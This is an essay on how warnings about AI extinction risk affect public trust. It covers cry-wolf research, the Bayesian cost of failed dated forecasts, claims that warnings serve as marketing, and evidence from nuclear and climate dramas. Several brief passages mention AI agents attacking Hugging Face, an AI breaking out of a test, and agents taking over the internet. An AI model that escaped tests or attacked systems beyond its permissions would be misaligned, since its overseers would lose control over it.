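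An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. One group received 29 false alarms among 45 recommendations to salt, and another received 38 among 56, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The second group trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions.

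The cry-wolf effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the rate of false alarms brought no significant improvement. When the forecast included a probability, however, people followed the advice more often and made better choices. The effect therefore looks real but fairly small, and it depends on what people think a warning means. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) interpret the research as showing that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

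Failing to warn also reduces trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons. They bought less protection when forecasts often gave false alarms, and more when forecasts often missed extreme seasons. In the second case, they bought more even when the forecast was safe, because they no longer believed it. A missed disaster may also damage real authorities' reputations more than a false alarm does. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, later seemed justified even though the feared eruption never came, while failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

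None of this applies directly to AI, because people who hear a tornado siren know that tornadoes exist and that some earlier warnings were right. There has been no earlier extinction to confirm a warning about AI, so sceptics can point only to failed warnings. Smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, may partly make up for this, since someone who feared losing control of AI would expect to see incidents like these first.

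### What a failed forecast costs

How far trust should fall depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a warner is reliable, meaning that the warner's probabilities are right. If the warner isn't reliable, the listener assumes that nothing will happen. The warner puts a 90 per cent chance on disaster by a certain date, and the date passes quietly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the listener's new level of trust:

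new trust = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 9 per cent

The 0.1 is the chance of a quiet outcome if the warner was right, and the 1 is the chance if the warner was wrong. If the warner had said 10 per cent, the 0.1 would become 0.9, and trust would fall only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 per cent. The table also shows the result when the warner sets a new date each time, with the same probability, and three dates pass quietly.

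| Stated chance of disaster by each date | Trust after one quiet date | Trust after three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% |

A warner who gives a 10 per cent chance of an event by a certain date would have to see 22 such dates pass without it before losing as much trust as a warner who says 90 per cent loses after one. Moving the date after a confident forecast fails does little to help, because a second failure damages the odds that the warner is reliable as much as the first. This is a reason for warners to state a probability along with the date, since listeners who hear only a date will supply their own probability, but it is not a reason to state a lower number than they believe.

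Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would lose little credibility after a decade without catastrophe if people remembered the number. Coxon gave no probability, writing only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of this decade, and many people will probably remember that as a prediction. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

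The calculation also leaves out evidence that arrives before the date. Suppose an AI breaks out of a test, and the listener thinks this was three times as likely if the warner is reliable than if not. The listener's trust rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and when the 90 per cent forecast then fails, it drops to 23 per cent instead of 9. If people heeded the warning and prevented the disaster, the uneventful date is even weaker evidence against the warner, although the public may not give them credit. Engineers spent years fixing the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, but many people concluded from the uneventful New Year of 2000 that the danger had been imaginary. In 2026, hundreds of people in Wellington evacuated before a huge swell that did little damage, and Eaves and colleagues report that the media then asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. The researchers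 recommend that authorities publish a review after each event, explaining what they knew and why they acted.

Advocates could say in advance what they expect to see by a given year and later report what they got wrong. They could also make a forecast conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, so reaching 2030 without one would not refute it. But a forecast without a date can look like a way to avoid ever being wrong.

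People who warn about a risk have an incentive to sound certain. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was about 95 per cent confident for some participants and about 30 per cent confident for others. When participants learned the true weight after each guess, they gave low ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. In a second study, when that feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers persuaded people whether or not they were right, and people were less interested in buying information about a confident adviser's record.

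Someone who forecasts extinction in ten years gets no feedback until then, so they can benefit from sounding confident long before a failed forecast hurts their credibility. The media may strengthen this incentive. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic climate forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did.

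### Did the warners of 2023 speak too early?

Some people who feared extinction worried about credibility as soon as their warnings began to succeed. In 2023, a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists, whose movement has supported much of the research on AI risk, cautioned that this success might have come too soon. The contributor thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and imagined that by 2028 the public would find the fuss of 2023 rather silly and that scientists and politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would be embarrassed. Leaders might then be hardest to persuade when the most dangerous period began.

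The author wanted the warnings to continue, but advised advocates to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that preparation had to begin early anyway. The author also advised them not to antagonise researchers who studied AI's present harms, because five years later those researchers might seem to have been right.

One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the worst dangers were decades off, so few people would think the warners had cried wolf. The author accepted this as a strong objection. Another commenter disagreed, expecting useful and apparently harmless AI to convince people that the pessimists had held back something wonderful.

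Waiting for certainty may also leave no time to act. The most convincing proof that people can lose control of AI would be losing control of it, and laws take years to pass. Tornado forecasters face a smaller version of this choice, since warning earlier or more readily gives people more time but produces more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. The weather service therefore could not expect to save lives by trading one for the other, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

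By late 2026, events had favoured the more optimistic reply. AI had become much more capable, and public concern had risen since 2023, which is not what a strong cry-wolf effect would produce. But critics use the earlier warnings to cast doubt on later ones. An October 2026 article in *Fortune* opens with rogue AI, alarmed experts and calls for a moratorium, then reveals that it is describing March 2023. The polls can't show whether the individual scientists and politicians who gave early warnings have lost any standing.

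OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is an earlier example. In February 2019, the company announced a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called it an experiment. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

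Opinion is still divided on OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. The model now looks harmless next to ones that anyone can download, and critics often cite the episode as the industry's first false alarm. Defenders answer that OpenAI never predicted a disaster, that the nine-month delay did little harm, and that the decision got other developers to think about misuse before publishing a model. The fears also had some basis, since people now use language models to produce spam and fake news in bulk. OpenAI did hedge its warning, but the hedge disappeared from the headlines within a day or so, which is discouraging for anyone planning a warning.

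### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

In 2019, researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, an objection that has since become much more common. Its simplest form is that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their product sound powerful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents bring press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies themselves are the greater threat because of the damage they do to the environment.

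Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (*Fortune*, 2026) that a warning about AI can be sincere and still work as advertising, “intentional or not”. He points out that AI is extremely expensive, that its business model is still speculative, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share sales. To justify such prices, investors have to believe that AI will be among the most powerful technologies in history, and warnings that it could wipe out civilisation support that belief.

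The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with who gets to define the problem. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, he argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things other people can't understand, and has come to believe it. Journalists therefore treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on human extinction because they worked on AI. Ball has a point, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at forecasting what societies will do with it over a decade. That is a reason to examine the argument for the forecast, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right.

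His subtitle says that the AI industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the history he gives. The companies may have amplified the story, but outsiders were telling it first. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and he also mentions Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of them was selling an AI model. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both of the 2023 statements, has spent his career mainly at a university.

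Some insiders have also given up jobs or risked losing money to warn about AI. Coxon resigned, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the terms became public, but he could not have counted on that. A resignation is good evidence of sincerity because someone who only wanted to raise the share price would keep the shares.

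The companies have made fewer sacrifices. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. That probably cost it a great deal of business. OpenAI, by contrast, told the Senate in 2023 that AI needed regulation, then opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. A company could have honest objections to a particular bill, but critics can reasonably give more weight to how it responds to proposed laws than to its general statements about regulation.

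Serazio's own study of more than seventy recent AI commercials gives another reason for doubt. It found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and in the commercials he describes, AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they pay for publicity. A frightening prediction might still attract investors while putting customers off, but it also invites regulation, which can make shares worth less. No published experiment settles whether such warnings make investors value a company more. Researchers could test this by showing investors either a warning about extinction or a neutral article about the same company, then asking what they would pay for its shares.

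Most Americans do not seem to regard the warnings as a trick. In *Politico*'s September poll, 26 per cent thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The other 74 per cent may not all have believed the leaders, since some may have had no opinion.

Believing a warning is sincere is also different from trusting the person who gives it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views. Distrust of the industry evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about its product, and it may make some of them worry more.

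### Did the warnings help to build AI?

Warnings about AI can also encourage people to build it. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If he was right, Yudkowsky's two decades of trying to prevent an AI catastrophe backfired on a large scale.

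Altman was teasing a prominent critic when he said this, and it suited him to suggest that the critic had helped create the industry. He knew firsthand how OpenAI began, but not how DeepMind did.

The claim about DeepMind is still broadly right. Its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of their first major backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky had convinced of the danger, also invested, partly to have some influence over safety. But the founders did not get their ambition from Yudkowsky's warnings. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since his youth. Yudkowsky's circle supplied introductions and early money, which the founders might have found elsewhere,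 though probably not as soon.

Fear of AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI, and later helped to start Anthropic. Both are now among the companies leading the race. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Elon Musk in writing that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk, who had also been recommending Bostrom's book, has said he helped found OpenAI because he thought Google's Larry Page cared too little about safety. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety, and Tallinn led their first large funding round in 2021.

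Some kind of race would have happened without the warnings. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012 because researchers had better data and faster chips, and Google was already investing heavily. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but Google was slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot to the public. The warnings probably affected who leads the industry more than whether it exists. They may also have brought today's systems forward by a few years, though no one can measure that with any confidence.

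These early warnings mostly reached engineers, philosophers and rich investors, and hardly any were aimed at the general public. If they sped up AI development, they did so through the kind of expert conversations that advocates of quiet work prefer, because the listeners, unlike most voters, had the money and skill to build the technology they feared. On this point, the record counts more against private persuasion than against public alarm.

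It is harder to tell whether warnings have led governments to pursue AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay that warned about superintelligence and also urged the United States to build it before China. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission had many other reasons to worry about Chinese technology. In 2017, a year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, China had published its own plan to lead the world in AI. Demonstrations of what AI can do have probably influenced governments at least as much as warnings have.

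The danger that warnings will advertise AI's power must be smaller now than in 2010. Thiel and Tallinn backed an idea that most investors thought absurd. An investor in 2026 has seen AI products and the chipmakers' profits, and learns little about AI's potential from hearing that it might kill everyone. The race has already started, so someone who stays silent to avoid starting one gives up the benefits of a warning needlessly.

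Warnings could still promote AI to military officials, who may know that it is powerful without having thought about how they could use it. Dario Amodei's warning that a group of agents could take over the internet might lead a general to consider using such agents as weapons. But generals want weapons that obey orders, so a warning that nobody knows how to control the agents should appeal to them less than one about how much damage the agents could do to an enemy.

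## What disaster dramas did to opinion on nuclear power and nuclear war

A drama can bring a warning to far more people than an essay or open letter can, and it can help them picture the danger. So advocates who find that the public can't imagine an AI catastrophe have reason to want a film about one. The closest precedents are dramas about nuclear accidents and nuclear war. Researchers studied some of these in detail, but not the most successful recent one.

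### HBO's *Chernobyl*

In May 2019 the American network HBO began showing *Chernobyl*, a five-part series about the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. By HBO's count, more than eight million people watched it (Wellerstein 2019). The series also revived interest in the accident. The Moscow Times (2019) reported a sharp jump in Google searches for Chernobyl, and a company that runs tours of the site expected twice as many visitors as the year before. A nuclear expert at Greenpeace said that people "had totally forgotten" until the series reminded them.

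Craig Mazin, who wrote the series, did not intend it as a warning about nuclear power. He explained the disaster as "the cost of lies", according to *Why everyone should watch HBO's Chernobyl* (2019), an article from KTH, a Swedish technical university. In a tweet quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he said the lesson was the danger of "lying, arrogance and suppression of criticism", not that modern nuclear power is dangerous.

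Supporters of nuclear power doubted that viewers would see it that way. Davies (2019), in *The real fallout from Chernobyl*, complained that the series shows Europe threatened by a four-megaton explosion, which no power station could produce. It also implies that everyone who watched the fire from a railway bridge died, although no reliable record shows this. Davies argued that such exaggeration can kill, because people who fear radiation do harmful things to avoid it. She cites estimates that, after the real accident, women ended 50,000 to 200,000 wanted pregnancies out of fear, some in countries where radiation had hardly risen.

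Opponents of nuclear power hoped for the reaction that Davies feared. In *TV series success has pro-nukers panicking*, Gunter was delighted that millions of people might now realise how dangerous reactors are. She regretted that Mazin did not oppose nuclear power himself and called this "a rookie error", arguing that he had studied the Soviet Union but not the American industry.

The series could also have had the opposite effect, as Gunter's complaint suggests, because a viewer who blames Soviet secrecy for the explosion may conclude that reactors in open societies are safe. Some people in the industry also welcomed the attention. In *Chernobyl drama sparks huge interest in nuclear, so let's talk about it*, a blog post from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a researcher on nuclear waste called the series "a fantastic opportunity" to explain her work. So it is not obvious whether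 the series should have made viewers more or less favorable to nuclear power.

A study comparing viewers with similar non-viewers could help settle this, but nobody appears to have published one. Wellerstein thought in October 2019 that it was too early to judge, and his impressions came from friends, colleagues and online forums. Svetlana Alexievich, the Belarusian writer whose interviews with survivors inspired parts of the series, said it had completely changed how Belarusians saw the disaster. She was well placed to notice, but WISE International, which quotes her, offers no measurements to support her impression.

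The Levada Center interviewed 1,608 Russians between 27 June and 4 July 2019, a few weeks after the last episode of *Chernobyl*. The Moscow Times reported that 30 per cent thought a second Chernobyl disaster could happen in the coming years, down from 69 per cent in 2000 and the lowest share in two decades. A Levada sociologist said the share had fallen because the generation that remembered the accident was disappearing. The series evidently did not restore the old level of fear in Russia, but without a poll from April 2019, before it began, nobody can say whether it raised fear a little.

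### Support for nuclear power after 2019

Americans became more favourable to nuclear power in the years after the series. Gallup found them evenly split in March 2019, two months before the first episode. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 55 per cent were in favour in March 2023 and 61 per cent in 2025. On a separate question, Gallup (2026) found that the share who wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power rose from 32 per cent in March 2019 to 39 per cent in 2021 and 46 per cent in 2026.

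These figures make it unlikely that the series turned Americans against nuclear power permanently. It may still have lowered support, which might have risen even further without it. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* reports that Americans have generally liked nuclear power more when oil was expensive. High inflation, the electricity needs of data centres and worries about the climate may also have raised support.

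Gallup also did not ask between March 2019 and March 2022 whether people favoured nuclear power, so its polls could have missed a temporary fall in support. A study of Twitter gives some idea of how fast such a fall might fade. L'Her, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies*, trained a language model to sort more than 26 million English tweets about energy from 2009 to 2022 into positive and negative. They then measured how long it took for half of the positivity lost after an accident to return, which they call the half-life.

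For minor nuclear incidents, the half-life was little more than a day. For the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, it was 11.3 months, and the full recovery took over three years. By 2019, tweets about nuclear power were as positive as they had been before Fukushima. If *Chernobyl* had cut American support by five points in June 2019, and the effect had faded at the same rate as Fukushima's, the remaining loss would have been:

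- after 21 months (March 2021): 5 × 0.5^(21 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 1.4 points
- after 33 months (March 2022): 5 × 0.5^(33 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 0.7 points

An ordinary poll could not detect either. The fall would have been real, and it might have mattered to a politician deciding about a reactor in the summer of 2019.

The Twitter study also gives a rough upper limit on the series' effect there. The two largest drops in positive tweets about nuclear power came after Fukushima and after Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022. The series came between them, so any drop it caused on Twitter was smaller than those two. But people who tweet in English don't represent any country's population, and the model could misread sarcasm, which is a particular problem here because many young viewers made jokes out of the series' dialogue.

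Real accidents can change opinion in polls too. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 25,000 people in 42 countries, which found that acceptance of nuclear power fell overall after Fukushima. The size of the fall was related to distance from the accident, among other factors.

The best hint that *Chernobyl* did some lasting damage comes from questions about safety. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found that 57 per cent of Americans rated the safety of nuclear plants highly, a less favourable result than a decade earlier. Bisconti suggested that the dramatisation of Chernobyl might be one reason, along with the fighting around Zaporizhzhia and talk of Iran's nuclear plans. This is only a guess based on timing, and she did her earlier surveys for the industry's lobby group.

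However, 72 per cent in the same survey favoured nuclear energy, so people can evidently trust reactors less than they used to and still want them. The need for electricity may outweigh the fear. Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, found record support of 77 per cent. Among people who called energy a very serious problem, 44 per cent strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Fear can also matter more close to home. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area. A question about national energy policy would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a drama had made people more afraid of reactors.

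### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City before the missiles land and afterwards, as they sicken and starve. President Reagan was building up the country's nuclear forces at the time, and a large movement was demanding that both sides freeze their arsenals. Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. Publicity began well in advance, so researchers could measure opinion before the broadcast, which nobody seems to have done for *Chernobyl*.

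The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film. According to *Nightwatch*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research (Kim, 2020), they found small gains in knowledge about nuclear issues. People also became gloomier about the aftermath of a war, including whether there would be enough supplies and whether the country could rebuild. But they did not think a war was any more likely, and their views on matters such as defence spending hardly changed.

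Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking about more than government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. They also thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions would help. Other studies of the film found no change in that confidence.

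Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the controversy around the film, which had filled newspapers for weeks. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva because the first new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. This could also have made people interviewed afterwards more worried about nuclear war, whether or not they had seen the film.

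If the publicity did reach people who missed the film, comparing viewers with non-viewers understates the film's effect. Suppose the film and its publicity together raised worry by 12 points among viewers and by 9 points among everyone else. The comparison would show an effect of only three points. The same problem would affect a study of any drama that becomes a national event, which is the kind advocates most want to make.

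Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys just before and after *The Day After* aired, on the same evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not change much. To see whether people acted, the researchers also checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement against nuclear weapons.

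The one surprise was that Reagan gained support. Crossen and colleagues describe this as a rally round the flag, the tendency of people to support their leader when they feel threatened. ABC may have contributed by following the film with a live interview in which George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, defended the government's policy. For activists who had hoped the film would weaken Reagan, it backfired in the wide sense. Viewers accepted the warning that nuclear war would be dreadful, but some apparently concluded that the country needed a strong president to prevent it.

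Surveys taken the same evening cannot rule out slower effects, since people might take months to join a campaign. But there are good reasons to expect that the film mobilised few people. Kim reports that its makers left out arms control and the nuclear freeze because the director wanted to show what a war would be like, not argue for a policy. Most Americans already favoured a freeze by both sides, and most already expected to die in a nuclear war. The people most willing to protest had already started, and about a million of them marched in New York in June 1982, 17 months before the film.

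*Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, an older short documentary about the two cities and their survivors, had similarly limited effects. Kim describes a 1972 study in which the film made viewers more anxious about nuclear weapons and less keen to survive a nuclear war. Viewers did not come to think war was more likely, but they did think it would take more provocation to justify starting one. That last result is encouraging for anyone who uses horror to make people more cautious.

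### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

*The Day After* may have had its greatest effect on Ronald Reagan, who watched a tape at Camp David on 10 October 1983, before it was broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Some admirers of the film link his viewing to the treaty and argue that the film changed the course of the Cold War.

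The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt, but it doesn't show that he changed his policy. In the same entry, he wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He already believed both. In April 1982 he had said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

Other events that autumn pushed Reagan in the same direction. Soon after he saw the film, military officers briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. In November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, and Reagan later learned how frightened they had been. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The treaty also required a willing Soviet leader, and Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985. The film probably strengthened a fear Reagan already had and could have made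 him slightly more willing to negotiate, but crediting it with the treaty would overstate its effect.

If the film influenced the president, it did so at a private viewing almost six weeks before the broadcast. The 80 million people who saw it later had no part in that, and they seem to have supported him more afterward rather than put more pressure on him. So any influence the film had on him would be better evidence for quiet persuasion than for public alarm.

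### Other dramas about nuclear and climate disaster

Kim's own research was on *Madam Secretary*, a political drama on the American network CBS. In the episode "Nightwatch", shown on 20 May 2018, the government nearly retaliates against a nuclear attack that turns out to be a false alarm. Kim used surveys of the show's regular audience from a few days before the episode and from the following week or so. Of the 295 people who answered both times, 180 had seen the episode and 115 had not yet seen it but expected to. The second group was a sensible comparison because they were also fans of the show.

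Two factual questions in the surveys tested whether people knew what "hair-trigger alert" means and whether anyone can turn a missile around after launch. Viewers improved by 0.16 more correct answers than non-viewers, or about one extra correct answer for every six people (p = 0.053). Viewers and non-viewers did not differ clearly in their attitudes to nuclear policy, their belief that the risk could be reduced or their willingness to take political action. But the study was too small to rule out modest effects. The true difference in attitudes, measured on a seven-point scale, could have been anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.5.

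The gain in knowledge came only from viewers who were more liberal and already more opposed to nuclear weapons. More conservative and hawkish viewers reported stronger positive emotions about the episode but learned less from it. Evidently, people can enjoy a story and ignore its message. Many of the tweets Kim collected also praised the show and had little to do with nuclear weapons.

The same series' episode about climate change may have done better. In it, a huge typhoon threatens the island nation of Nauru, and the characters have to evacuate everyone. Climate Advocacy Lab reports that viewers became substantially more concerned about climate change, and that many of the changes in attitude lasted at least two weeks. The two episodes differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why one worked better, though a typhoon threatening a country is easier to dramatise than a launch procedure.

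The effect of *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a Californian nuclear plant, is impossible to measure because a real accident followed so soon after its release. In the film, which opened on 16 March 1979, a character warns that an accident could leave an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made the film look prophetic, while the film gave people a picture of what might be happening inside the reactor. Wellerstein counts it among the films that have profoundly shaped how people think about nuclear risks. He may be right, but anyone who turned against nuclear power that spring could have been reacting to the accident, and the new regulation that followed was a response to the accident.

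Researchers have better evidence on two films about climate change. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the climate collapses and New York freezes within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public perceptions of climate change, found that Americans who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than those who had not, and more willing to act on it. But people who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to see it. National opinion did not shift, because only about a tenth of adults had seen the film. Even if it had made an extra 20 per cent of its viewers worried, the national figure would have risen by only two points.

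Thomas Lowe and colleagues avoided part of that problem by questioning British cinema-goers before and after the same film. Viewers left more concerned about climate change but less convinced that it would cause extreme events. Many could not tell which parts of the film were science and which were invented. This result should worry anyone who wants to warn by exaggeration.

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), a documentary in which the former vice-president Al Gore lectures on global warming, offers rare evidence that a film can make people spend money. The economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments for projects meant to cancel out a buyer's emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50 per cent within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to places farther away. He found little evidence that these buyers bought offsets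 again a year later.

Unlike *The Day After*, Gore's film ended with a list of things viewers could do, which may help explain the purchases. Its presenter was also a famous Democrat, which is unlikely to have helped persuade Republicans. Republicans and Democrats drifted further apart on climate change in the following years, although nobody can say how much of the split the film caused.

### What the cases have in common

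The table compares the dramas with the most useful evidence. Blank results are common because most researchers stopped measuring soon after the credits.

| Drama | Attitudes | Attention or knowledge | Duration | Who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chernobyl* | Unknown | Searches and tourism rose | Unknown | Unknown |
| *The Day After* | Little change on policy; more support for Reagan | Nuclear war became more salient | Mostly unknown | Non-viewers as well as viewers |
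| *Madam Secretary*, nuclear episode | No clear change | Slight gain in knowledge | Measured within nine days | Liberal viewers |
| *The Day After Tomorrow* | Viewers more concerned, but less convinced of extreme events | Viewers confused fact and fiction | Mostly unknown | Cinema-goers, too few to move national opinion |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Offset purchases rose | Not measured in the offset study | Little sign of repeat purchases after a year | People who lived near a cinema showing it |

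Drama can still persuade people. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who saw nothing relevant, audiences moved towards a story's message by 0.28 standard deviations in their attitudes and 0.21 in their behaviour. These effects are about as large as those of frightening health messages, and they were similar in size after a delay.

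Most of these experiments dealt with health or prejudice. On those topics, a story can show a character doing what the audience should do, such as taking an HIV test. No character in *The Day After* could show viewers how to prevent a nuclear war. The experiments also had control groups that had heard nothing about the drama, whereas nearly everyone in 1983 had heard about *The Day After*. Effects tended to be larger in laboratory and online studies than in the field, so a film that people half-watch at home may have a smaller effect.

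Dramas were especially good at reducing prejudice against groups of people, perhaps because audiences come to sympathise with the characters. If so, a film with a likeable AI could make viewers trust AI more, even if the plot is meant as a warning.

Rahmani and colleagues found no significant effect on how important people considered an issue, but few studies had measured this and the estimates were imprecise. *The Day After* did make nuclear war more salient, at least for a while. A more recent film, *A House of Dynamite*, suggests that such attention can be brief. In the film, officials have 18 minutes to respond to a single nuclear missile heading for the United States. Just Security reports that viewers searched Google to learn about nuclear policy in the first week after Netflix began streaming it in October 2025, but that the searches dropped off quickly.

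A test of that film's trailer also shows how advocates can overrate their evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned a study in which 1,000 Americans watched the trailer and another 1,000 watched something unrelated. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, reports that 68.8 per cent of those who saw the trailer said reducing nuclear risks was personally important to them, a larger share than in the other group. He does not give the other group's figure, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. He adds that people who see the whole film "will surely feel even more strongly". They might, but a trailer is made to excite people in two minutes, and viewers of the full film have nearly two hours to think of objections.

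People who start out knowing little seem to learn the most. In the studies of *The Day After* that Kim reviewed, younger, less educated and politically inexperienced viewers were the most likely to report learning something. At Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, newcomers likewise changed their estimates of AI risk more than people who already knew the arguments. This is good news for advocates, because television reaches many people who would never attend a lecture on AI.

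A drama may be better at reaching those people than at persuading them. Rahmani and colleagues also looked at 14 comparisons between a story and a plain message with the same content, and found no significant difference in persuasion. With so few comparisons, stories could still have a modest advantage. But if the result holds, the main reason to fund a film about AI is that millions of people will choose to watch it, far more than anyone could expect to read a briefing paper.

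### How far the comparison with AI goes

Every nuclear drama could draw on a real event. People who watched *The Day After* knew about Hiroshima, and viewers of *Chernobyl* could look up photographs of the ruined reactor. People remember no comparable AI disaster. Most have seen machines turn on their makers only in films such as *The Terminator*, which they have long known are fiction. A new film about a rogue AI might therefore remind them of other films, and it could make the danger seem less likely to them, as *The Day After Tomorrow* did with extreme weather for a British audience.

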